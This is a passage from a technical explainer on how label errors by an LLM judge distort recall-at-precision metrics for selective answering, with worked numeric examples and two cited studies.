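| In the 98 percent group | 0.85 | 0.92 | 75% |
| In the 20 percent group | 0.91 | 0.96 | 88% |

The top group really contains 10 errors, 40 fewer than the precision target allows. If wrong labels add 20 apparent errors, that margin shrinks to 20, and the system can add only 100 answers from the middle group instead of 200. Measured recall falls by 10 points although only 2 percent of the labels are wrong. The same number of wrong labels at the bottom raises recall slightly, because those answers were already below the threshold and drop out of the denominator.

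With 40 of the top group's 500 answers mislabelled, the group's measured precision is exactly 90 percent and R@P90 is 64 percent. One more mislabelled answer lowers precision to 89.8 percent, and R@P90 then drops to zero if all 500 answers share a score.

Labeling a wrong answer as correct is more dangerous for users. If the judge marks all 10 errors in the top group as correct, the system appears to have 50 errors to spare and gives 250 answers from the middle group. Measured precision is then 90 percent, but true precision is 88.7 percent.

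A judge can be acceptable for one purpose and poor for another. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, the open model gpt-oss-20b, against human labels on 300 outputs. It wrongly accepted only one, while four newer models each wrongly accepted between 8 and 21, but it also rejected 25 correct answers. They consider this reassuring because it means a lenient judge did not make their reported error rates too low.

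The rejections matter more for R@P90. If a judge rejects more than 10 percent of correct answers regardless of confidence, even a flawless system will have a measured precision below 90 percent. The correct answers that gpt-oss-20b rejected were probably mostly less confident ones, since Zhang and colleagues measured error rates as low as 2 percent on TriviaQA at 46 percent coverage. But with a precision target of 99 percent, even a few rejections among the most confident answers would determine the measured recall.

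Wrong labels do not always change which method scores higher. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* graded answers by exact match, then had a person review 150 outputs with suggestions from ChatGPT. The review found 40 correct answers among those marked wrong and confirmed all 64 that were marked correct. Correcting the labels barely changed the selector's advantage in average utility over the P(True) threshold on TriviaQA, which went from 0.0183 to 0.0180. The 150 outputs were only a small part of the test set and were chosen to cover different kinds of case, so the 40 mistakes do not give an overall rate of label errors.

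The same sensitivity makes R@P90 fairly quick to check. In the 1,000-answer example, the labels mark only 70 of the 700 answers above the threshold as wrong, and a person can review those in an hour or two. The reviewer also needs to check a random sample of the answers marked correct, because reviewing only the 70 would miss wrong answers labeled correct and could only raise measured precision.
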